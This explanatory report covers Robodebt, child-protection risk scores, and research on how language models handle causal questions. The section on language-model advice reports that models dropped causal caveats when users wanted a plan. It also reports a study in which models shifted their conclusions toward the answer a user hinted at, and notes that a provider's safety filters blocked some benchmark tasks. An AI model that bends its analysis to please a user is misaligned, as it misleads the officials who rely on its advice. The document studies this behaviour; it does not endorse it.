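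The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records the government's admission that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged tax data. The court declared such debts invalid where officials had relied only on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight. The exception for constant earnings makes sense because the first bracket in the formula above is then zero.

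Matching records did find real overpayments when somebody then checked what people had earned. Of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action, about 202,000 had debts that officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and other information the recipients supplied. The court thought these recipients' claims were weak, and they received nothing from the 2021 settlement.

These figures cannot show how often a gap meant an overpayment. The class action covered people with debts, so it left out anyone who answered the first letter and cleared themselves. Some of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts may also have owed something. The government cancelled their debts because it had no valid basis for them, whether or not every report had been correct.

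The scheme also looks less clearly like an honest mistake than it once did. In 2021 the court found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and was inclined to see a "massive" blunder rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had not seen. These led to a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. Beach considered this claim stronger for the period from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's problems were well known. The parties settled, so no court has ruled on it.

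### Compensation and cost

Under the 2021 settlement the government paid A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

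People who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than they owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the unlawful debt harmed them. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

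Even in the compensation scheme, some victims have to find evidence from years ago. One person who objected to the settlement argued that people in severe hardship had been unable to get medical help or keep records at the time. Beach approved the terms anyway, and the choice of a fixed payment spares most of those who repaid money from having to prove their loss. Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026.

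The government had expected the 2015 package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. A reasonable estimate of the scheme's extra cost is the roughly A$660 million in two settlements, plus whatever the government spent on running the scheme and working out the refunds. SBS News reports a cost of more than A$2.4 billion, but that figure appears to add the settlements to the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, about A$1 billion of which the government never collected.

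## Child-protection scores trained on the agency's own decisions

A payslip could show what someone accused under Robodebt had earned, but no record shows how much danger a child is in at home. A lot of abuse and neglect never comes to light. Developers therefore train risk scores for child-protection agencies on something the agencies do record, such as whether a child later went into foster care, which is itself a decision of the system that will use the score.

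The first such tool in the United States was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate.

### What call screeners see

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse. For other reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Screeners could already look up a family in the county's data warehouse, which held more than 640 million records on about a million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). The records cover child welfare, mental health and drug services, jail and public benefits. Screeners had little guidance on how to use these records, and the county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

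The tool turns these records into a score from 1 to 20 for each child in the home. Race is not an input. The screener sees only the highest score, except in the clearest cases, when the screen shows no number (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and often do. The county says that the investigators who visit families never see the score.

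### What a removal measures

The score estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that prediction because people report families for many reasons besides serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a stronger sign of danger because a court has to agree to it.

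But removals also depend on how readily officials investigate and remove children, and on how much they know about a family. The county has a record of a parent who gets drug treatment through its own programme, but probably not of one who pays a private clinic. Removal is therefore a proxy label, as cost was in the care-management software.

In an invented example, an agency receives reports about 1,000 children in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 10% are in serious danger. The agency investigates 60% of the reports about group A and 40% of those about group B. After an investigation it removes half of the children in danger and, by mistake, 5% of the others:

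Group A: 600 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57 removals

Group B: 400 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 38 removals

A model trained on all 2,000 reports would rate group A as 50% riskier. Predicting removal only for families the agency investigates, as the Allegheny tool is meant to do, solves this problem, because the removal rate is then 9.5% in both groups. But suppose investigators are also more suspicious of group A and wrongly remove 10% of its safe children. Group A's removal rate would then rise to 14%, and the removal records wouldn't show which removals were mistakes.

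The label also covers a different period from the one that concerns screeners. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the tool uses foster care as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, while workers focus on whether a child is safe now.

### How a score could confirm itself

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) notes that the decision to investigate can change the outcome the model predicts. For example, a useless score might put 1,000 families in a high-risk group and 1,000 in a low-risk group when an investigation would lead to a removal 9.5% of the time in both. If the agency investigated 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group, it would remove children from about 67 high-risk families and 29 low-risk ones. Anyone who compared the scores with later removals would think the score worked.

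An investigation also becomes part of a family's history, which can raise the family's score the next time someone reports them. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with the state office that represents parents, calls this a feedback loop.

Hiding the score from investigators weakens the loop, because they decide on removal without knowing the score. But it may not always stay hidden. In one Allegheny case, the parents' lawyer says a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." An investigation could also prevent a removal by bringing the family help, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

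### Before and after the tool in Allegheny

Much of the evidence from Allegheny compares scores or decisions with removals, so it doesn't fully avoid this problem. In 2018 Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues described how the tool was built and audited for fairness. They found that screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and severity more closely than the score, and that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the investigations the score was supposed to make mandatory. The model's AUC was 0.72, according to an internal county report from 2019, which means it ranked families moderately well by their chance of losing a child to foster care, but not necessarily by the danger to the child.

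The county also paid for an independent evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that the evaluators found the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children shrank by 32%. They also found that the county opened 20% fewer cases after neglect reports. But case openings fell by a similar proportion after abuse reports, which the county has to investigate whatever the score, so something other than the tool may explain the fall.

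Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that screeners could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The gap fell by 3.3 points afterwards. Most of the reduction came from high-scoring reports, where investigation is the default. The overall gap widened again in later years, though the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

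The county also seemed to miss fewer serious cases. The share of reports that screeners dismissed and that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan led the work on the tool, so they have an interest in the result. A more basic limit is that this measure leaves out children who suffered at home without anyone noticing.

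### When screeners overrule the score

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares what Allegheny screeners decided while using the tool with what the tool would have decided alone. The screeners' overrides narrowed the racial gap in investigations that the tool alone would have produced. The screeners knew things about a report that weren't in the score. One worker dismissed someone's prison term from ten years ago because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens (2022), a research lab involved in the study.

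This finding is compatible with that of Rittenhouse and colleagues because the two studies make different comparisons. Screeners with the tool can make less unequal decisions than either screeners without it or the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that the tool was never meant to work alone, although the default for high scores brings it somewhat closer to doing so.

It is less certain whether the tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it. Cheng and colleagues first found that it was 4.5% more accurate, judged by removals and repeat reports. In an *Extended Analysis* (2022) of the results, they found that it was 2% less accurate and could draw no clear conclusion.

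Better evidence that screeners don't follow the score blindly comes from a software fault that made the tool display some wrong scores in its first year. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong scores they were shown.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded the middle ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. They rarely changed their decisions to match it.

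### A trial with hospital records

To find out whether a score protects children, researchers need to compare similar families with and without it, using an outcome the agency doesn't control. Grimon and Mills did this in *Better Together?* (2025; latest version February 2026), which studied a tool from the same developers in a large Colorado county.

The county's tool also predicted removal within two years, mostly from a family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest reports and chose about 30% for investigation. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see the score only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children, and those reported again stayed in the same group. Workers didn't have to look at the score, but their notes show they did in at least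 73% of cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then counted hospital visits of kinds that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report.

| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% |
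| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −44% |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% |

All six measures fell, though none of the falls is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. An index combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. When they counted separate visits instead, they found a fall of 13%, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.10). So the score probably reduced harm, but by how much is very uncertain.

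The evidence that the score reduced disparities is weaker. Without the score, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had more harm-related hospital visits than other children. The point estimates suggest that the score reduced these gaps, and the gap for Black children, by 50% to 80%, but the reductions could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to how their statistical software handled the test.

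There was a clearer change in whom the teams investigated. When teams didn't have the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score. The two rates were close when teams had the score. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

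The software calculated scores for both groups of families and was equally accurate for both. The groups differed only in whether the team saw the scores, so a study of accuracy could not have produced these findings. Hospitals recorded the outcome, so the trial also didn't depend on removal being a good label.

### How workers can do better than the score

The score changed which children teams investigated, while the total number of investigations and the share of children investigated at each level of risk stayed about the same. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose teams had the score also had fewer harm-related hospital visits later, although that result was only marginally significant.

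Grimon and Mills think the score let workers concentrate on the new allegation instead of piecing together a family's history. There is some support for this in the notes, where teams with the score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and about what was new or had happened before. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

Workers may also have considered what a visit would achieve. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have added little. Taking this into account would be a form of benefit targeting, which isn't possible with the score alone.

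The trial can't show directly that workers using the score make better decisions than the score alone would, because the law didn't allow the software to make decisions by itself. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. If investigations had a realistic effect, children did slightly better when the teams decided, even under assumptions that favoured the rule, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. There is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped workers make better decisions than that workers outperformed the score alone.

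It is also uncertain whether the Allegheny tool has the same effect, since the Colorado teams discussed each report together and had no default to override. A second trial suggests that how an agency uses a score matters. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score for 4,752 reports. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted on high scores. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. There was no evidence that racial disparities widened. But a fall in reports is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries, partly because moving a child to foster care may change who can report maltreatment.

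### The tool's present status

Allegheny County still uses the tool. Its Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This overstates what the score measures, because the model was trained on court-ordered removals.

By January 2023, the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). One complaint came from Andrew Hackney, who has lasting damage from a stroke, and Lauren Hackney, who has an attention disorder. The county took their baby daughter into care after she was hospitalized for dehydration. Their lawyer told ABA Journal that the department formally opened an investigation that February. The department declined to comment and does not appear to have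 published an outcome. The Hackneys' case can't show whether the score influenced the removal.

Putnam-Hornstein defends using parents' mental health and drug use as inputs, saying they are important to assessing risk. They may well be, but a model trained on removals can't separate the danger these problems pose to a child from officials' distrust of parents who have them. Oregon dropped its screening tool in 2022. Allegheny County has revised its model and default rules several times, and in 2024 it said it might show screeners separate scores for different outcomes. It also listed measuring the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

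## What language models advise when they are shown a correlation

The tools in the earlier cases gave staff a score, a map or a list. A manager, official or doctor can now describe a pattern to a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and ask what to do about it. Current models can usually explain why a correlation doesn't prove causation. But they may not mention this to someone who only wants a plan, and they may not be able to work out which experiment would show whether the relationship is causal.

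### Causal caution in business advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four models would avoid making causal claims when the evidence was too weak to support them. The paper calls this causal caution. In each of its six scenarios, an organisation had adopted AI and then seen a change, such as faster report-writing or fewer meetings, but something else could explain the change. For example, a firm with fewer meetings might have adopted AI because it had already decided to cut meetings.

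Each scenario had an academic version and a practical version. The academic version gave the figures, told the model to examine them from a causal perspective, and asked whether they showed that AI had caused the change. The practical version asked for management advice. Each model answered each version ten times, for a total of 480 answers.

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models, then scored every answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 0 if it treated the correlation as causal, and 1 if it gave only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully". It had to give a specific alternative explanation to score 2, and explain what the evidence lacked, such as a control group, to score 3. Okumura counted scores of 2 and 3 as cautious.

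| Model | Cautious answers, academic version | Practical version | Practical version, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second run of the practical version. After each answer, Okumura asked the model to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships". Among answers that had lacked caution, the share that became cautious after this request ranged from 71.4% for Gemini to 100% for GPT 5.5.

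The two versions did not show the models the same data, so the large drop between the first two columns is not a direct comparison. Only one of the six practical prompts repeated the figures. In that prompt, a company had heard that another firm's reports took 40% less time after the firm introduced AI, and asked how to judge whether to do the same. Both Claude models and GPT 5.5 were each cautious in all ten of their answers, as in the academic version, and Gemini was cautious in four. The other five prompts asked for things like a way to win an investment committee's approval, and gave no statistic to question. Only one of the 200 answers to those five prompts was cautious.

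Okumura's second version changed the information in the question as well as its context, because it deliberately left out the figures. The aim was to change only the context, but a model can hardly be expected to question a correlation it wasn't shown. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models ignore a weak correlation whenever someone wants practical advice. In the one scenario that repeated the figures, three of the four models didn't ignore it, although that scenario asked "How should we judge this?", which invites more doubt than a request for help with a pitch.

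The other five prompts are still useful because people often ask for help with a plan after drawing the causal conclusion themselves. The models helped with these plans without asking how anyone knew they would work. Someone who asks how to present AI as a way to cut staff should probably hear that firms which cut staff after buying AI may have done so for other reasons.

Asking a model to reconsider is an easy remedy, but it depends on the user already suspecting a problem. The request also mentions causal relationships, which the scoring looked for, so some improvement was likely. Okumura suggests having one AI system propose a plan and another check the plan's causal claims, but did not test this.

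The experiment was also limited to Japanese prompts about business. Okumura, the only author, designed the scoring and checked it on 50 practical answers from one model, agreeing with the automatic score on 90% of them. The scores measure caveats, not the quality of the advice, so an answer that sensibly recommended a small pilot without naming a rival explanation or a comparison group could have scored only 1.

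### The same data with a hint about the answer

A fairer test of user pressure would keep the evidence the same. Allen and Peterson (2026) did this in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, using simulated prices from 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They built a known effect of the mergers into the data. An analyst could recover it with difference-in-differences, which compares the price change at the merged hospitals with the change at the others. If prices rose by $15 at merged hospitals and by $5 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be $10.

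Fourteen models analysed the data, with and without irrelevant cues about the result the user wanted. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion without a cue were often those whose conclusions shifted most with one. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyse data in more ways also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants. Training may add to the effect if the people who rate a model's answers prefer answers that match their expectations.

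This is stronger evidence than Okumura's that a user's wishes can change a causal conclusion, because everything relevant to the analysis stayed the same. But the paper dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

### Answering a causal question that someone else has posed

Models used to make basic causal mistakes even when the question was clear. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) tested three models on medical cases in which, for example, 40% of patients recovered after taking a pill and 40% recovered without it. All three systematically inferred a causal link in such cases, although these figures give no reason to think that the pill works.

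Newer models do much better on questions of this kind. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from October, gave 17 models questions about invented worlds, each governed by a hidden causal model. In some set-ups, the models could ask for records, or set a variable to a chosen value and see what happened. Fifty of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether one thing affects another, so guessing would get about half right. Nine of the models got at least 96% of these right in at least one of the set-ups that let them collect data, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 50 right.

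Some causal questions cannot be answered from the available data, and a good adviser should decline to answer them. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes such questions in a test of data analysis. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly according to how easily water passes through their soil. This permeability also affects erosion, but nobody has recorded it, so a simple comparison of erosion on irrigated and unirrigated fields would mislead.

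GPT-6 Astra gave the correct response to 96% of the questions with right-or-wrong answers, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 got 69%, but this probably understates its ability because its provider's safety filters blocked some of the tasks. Each run had only about 34 such questions. Because the score combines ordinary answers with decisions to decline, it doesn't show how often Astra declined when it should have. The instructions listed declining as a possible answer, so the test also doesn't show whether a model would raise the problem unasked.

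### Choosing which experiment to run

However good a model is, records alone may fit more than one causal story. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, use a standard example with two structures:

A → B → C

A ← B → C

Let A be a job-training course, B be motivation and C be finding work. In the first structure, the course motivates people, and motivated people find work. In the second, motivated people are more likely both to take the course and to find work, but the course has no effect. In both structures, people who took the course find work more often, and the difference disappears among people who are equally motivated. Offering the course at random would distinguish the two structures, because P(C | do(A)) depends on A only in the first.

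The other part of ACED tests how well AI agents, models that can take actions as well as answer questions, choose what to try. The agent is told that the output of a system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a clinical ward, has fallen. It can take 26 kinds of measurement and change about 25 controls. It can run up to 15 experiments, each returning data on 400 units, before it must recommend a fix and explain the cause.

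In one greenhouse, irrigation ran about 12 times a day, but the best rate was 25.6. This damaged the leaves through a nutrient problem that the agent couldn't observe. Canopy temperature and soil moisture were correlated with yield, but only because of hidden differences between groups of plants. Correcting the irrigation raised a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre a week, while a fix based on canopy temperature would have had no effect.

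Chen and colleagues built nine causal structures in which correlations mislead in different ways. The table shows how often the leading models fixed systems with three of these structures.

| Structure | How the data mislead | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded reversal | A change that would help looks harmful | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
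| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The first kind of confounding made blood-pressure drugs look harmful in the New Zealand heart data. The surrogate trap is like a hospital lowering its bills without making anyone healthier. To solve the hidden-subtype problem, the agent has to find out whom the treatment helps, give it only to them, and fix a second cause. Three times in the full set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 found the exact rule for whom to treat, but each time it left out the fix for the second cause.

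The scoring measures the benefit of a fix against the best one available. Write U for the expected true outcome:

benefit = (U(recommended fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

A fix passes if it scores at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, that means a yield of about 1,005 if correcting the irrigation is the best fix. The agent must also explain the cause mostly correctly for its answer to be accepted.

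On the main set of 54 systems, Chen and colleagues accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's answers, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model (one that anybody can download) scored below 4%. The order of the leading models is uncertain because Sol scored 43% in one run and 22% in another.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. These are the figures for the first run of each model.

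| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% |
| Tested it in the direction that helps | 89% | 87% | 44% |
| Ran a fix that worked | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Recommended a fix that worked | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% |

Opus often failed to try the right control, or moved it only in the wrong direction. The GPT-6 models usually found the right control but missed the right dose or a second control that was also needed. Across all 12 models in this part of the test, agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so the hard part was choosing which experiments to run.

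High scores on ready-made yes-or-no questions didn't predict success at repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got at least 96% of the questions right whenever it could collect data, yet it repaired almost nothing. The two GPT-6 models were the best at repairs but were not among the nine models that reached 96% on the questions.

A simple script fixed 51% of the systems, about as many as the best agent, Astra, which fixed 53%. The script ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three in both directions and then adjusted the dose. So even in data built to mislead, correlation was a useful guide to what to test, though a poor reason to act without testing. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the agents, because the script kept all its data while they saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to look back. When Astra could see the full history,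 the share of systems it fixed rose from 50% to 65%. The script never repaired a hidden subtype or a system with two independent causes.

Real institutions, such as welfare agencies, can rarely run 15 trials before making a decision. Chen and colleagues also assigned causal roles to the controls at random, so that knowledge of the subject would not help. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, doctors' knowledge of asthma exposed the problem.

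### Designing a study of a real policy

When a government can't run an experiment, researchers look for a comparison that comes close to one. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can design such studies. The researchers collected 744 published papers on real policies, including one on government support for rural grocery shops. They gave models a description of each policy, its setting and the aim of the research, but no data or causal diagram. The models had to choose a method, say whom to compare, list the variables to measure and state their assumptions.

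Shi and colleagues compared the models' designs with the original researchers' designs, using 74 papers from 2025 that the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 0.578 out of 1, but it scored 49.3% on choosing the method. Of the 74 papers, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a model that always gave that answer would have matched the original method in 57% of cases, which is better than GPT-5.1 did if the score counts only exact matches.

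Dividing the work among several AI agents, including one that criticised the design, raised the overall score to 0.665. But GPT-5.1's score for choosing the method rose only to 51.5%.

These results may understate the models' ability, because a policy can often be studied in more than one valid way and the scoring rewards the one the researchers chose. They are also out of date as a measure of what the best models can do, since the study didn't include any GPT-6 or Claude 5 models.

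### Whether models favour government intervention

People with different politics sometimes expect opposite effects from the same policy. Supporters of free markets usually expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of government intervention may expect it to protect jobs. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects that economists had reported in leading journals. For 878 results, the two sides disagreed and the evidence supported one of them, the intervention side in 507 and the market side in 371.

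Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly less accurate in those cases. The average accuracy gap was 8.5 percentage points for closed models, which companies keep private, and 14.2 for open ones. The gap was about 20 points in health care and 15 in welfare, but only 1 in trade.

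The gap is weaker evidence of political bias than it looks, because a model with no political leaning can also produce one. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 58% of the time because that side is right 58% of the time. It will be correct on 79% of the results that favour intervention and 71% of those that favour markets, a gap of eight points. However, its mistakes would be split evenly between the two sides, so an uneven split would be a sign of a lean. For every hundred mistakes, the closed models made about two more on the intervention side than on the market side, and the open models made about seven more. This suggests a small lean, mainly in the open models.

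Some of the accuracy gap may come from the text that models learn from. In two open models from the Qwen family, the gap existed before their developer trained them to follow instructions and grew afterwards, in one of them from about 10 to 20 points. Matching the questions for difficulty reduced the average gap across all 20 models only slightly, from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

The labels have limits too. Four language models classified what each political side would expect, although two economics professors accepted at least 93% of the classifications they checked. Published findings may also differ from the true effects of policies, because journals don't publish every result.

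Whatever causes the gap, an official who asks most of these models about a health policy is more likely to get a wrong answer if the evidence is against intervention, and could not tell this from the answer.

### From advice to decisions

None of these studies followed officials or doctors who acted on a model's causal advice. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey from September 2026, still lists as future work testing whether models' causal reasoning improves people's decisions.

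Okumura cites a randomised trial of 758 management consultants, in which using AI for tasks beyond its abilities worsened their judgement by 19 percentage points. The trial's researchers blamed overreliance on the AI but did not examine whether missing causal caveats contributed.

Caseworkers in the job-seekers' pilot and call screeners in Allegheny County didn't always follow a computer's advice. A language model's advice may be harder to resist than a bare number because it comes with fluent reasons. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen officials the same advice with or without a clear warning about causes, then comparing what they decided and what happened to the people affected.

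## How an adviser can state what it does not know about causes

An official who reads a language model's warning that a correlation doesn't prove a cause still has to decide what to do. It would help the official more to know how much good or harm an action might do, and which assumptions would narrow that range. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed several ways to work this out. One invented programme is enough to show how these methods work and what problems they have.

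Suppose a city offers a support programme to families, and 40% of them join. A year later, 70% of the families that joined are doing well by some agreed measure, compared with 50% of the rest. The gap of 20 percentage points may not be the effect of the programme, because families chose whether to join, and those that did may already have differed from the others.

### What the records show on their own

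Nobody saw how the families that joined would have done without the programme, or how the families that didn't join would have done in it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains a method Manski published in 1990, which fills in these missing outcomes with their worst and best possible values.

Let u be the percentage of non-joining families that would have done well in the programme, and v the percentage of joining families that would have done well without it. If every family joined, the percentage doing well would be

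0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × u = 28 + 0.6u

As u could be anything from 0 to 100, this is between 28% and 88%. If no family joined, the percentage doing well would be

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × v = 30 + 0.4v

which is between 30% and 70%. The treatment effect is the difference between the two. At worst it is 28 − 70 = −42 points, and at best it is 88 − 30 = +58.

This is partial identification, applied to an effect instead of a rate of welfare breaches. Without the records, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the data halve the range. But for a yes-or-no outcome, this method always gives a range 100 points wide that includes zero, because only one of each family's two possible outcomes can be observed. A larger sample would make the estimates of the 70% and the 50% more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range, because half of the possible outcomes would still be missing.

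### Adding assumptions one at a time

To narrow the range, an adviser has to assume something about the missing outcomes.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Range of effects, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −42 to +58 |
| Without the programme, joiners would have done at least as well as the others did | −42 to +38 |
| In the programme, the others would have done no better than joiners did | −42 to +20 |
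| The programme harms no family | 0 to +20 |
| Families joined as if at random | +20 |

If joiners would have done at least as well as the others without the programme, v is at least 50. Then at least 50% of all families would do well with no programme, and the best case falls to 88 − 50 = 38 percentage points. If the others would also have done no better in the programme than joiners did, u is at most 70. Then at most 70% of all families would do well if all joined, and the best case falls to 70 − 50 = 20 points. Both assumptions make sense if the programme attracts organised families with plenty of support.

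Every row uses the same records, so the range narrows only because of the assumptions. The zero in "0 to +20" reflects the adviser's assumption that the programme does no harm, but an official who saw only the range could easily mistake it for a finding.

The records fit equally well with the opposite possibility, that social workers steered struggling families into the programme, much as recruiters in Camden met patients during an unusually bad period. Joiners would then have done no better than the other families if both groups had been in the programme, or if neither had. On those assumptions, the effect is between +20 and +58 points. So the raw gap of 20 points is the largest possible effect if keen families joined, and the smallest if struggling ones did. The success rates can't show which kind of family joined, but the people who ran the recruitment may know.

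Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. But some assumptions are easier to defend than others, and comparing different places or staff can let a modest assumption narrow the range of possible answers considerably. In his example, the records of three doctors give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for a treatment's survival rate. If all three see patients who would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

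The usual complaint is that the ranges are too wide to use. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give an extreme case from American polling. In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered a poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those approached had answered. Without assumptions about the people who did not answer, the poll shows only that his support was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

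Manski rightly replies that if believable assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that they know less than they would like. But Dominitz and Manski also warn against the opposite mistake of ignoring credible information, which they call nihilism. A city that knows how it recruited families should use that knowledge rather than stop at the first row of the table.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

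An adviser can also do a sensitivity analysis, which means starting from the simple estimate and working out what it would take to overturn it. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) describes the usual form, which is to allow for hidden confounding up to a stated strength and calculate the resulting range of effects.

For the family programme, suppose joiners would have done d points better than the others in either situation, with the programme or without it. Then u is 70 − d and v is 50 + d, and the effect is

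(28 + 0.6 × (70 − d)) − (30 + 0.4 × (50 + d)) = 20 − d

The programme has no effect if d is 20. If the adviser thinks joiners could have been up to 10 points better or worse off anyway, the effect is between +10 and +30.

A concrete example makes d easier to judge. Suppose having a grandparent nearby raises a family's chance of doing well by 40 percentage points, with or without the programme. To produce the whole 20-point gap, the share of families with a grandparent nearby would have to be 50 points higher among joiners than non-joiners, for example 75% against 25%, since 0.4 × 50 = 20. Staff who know the families can say whether that is plausible. A weaker hidden cause couldn't explain the gap alone, though several together might.

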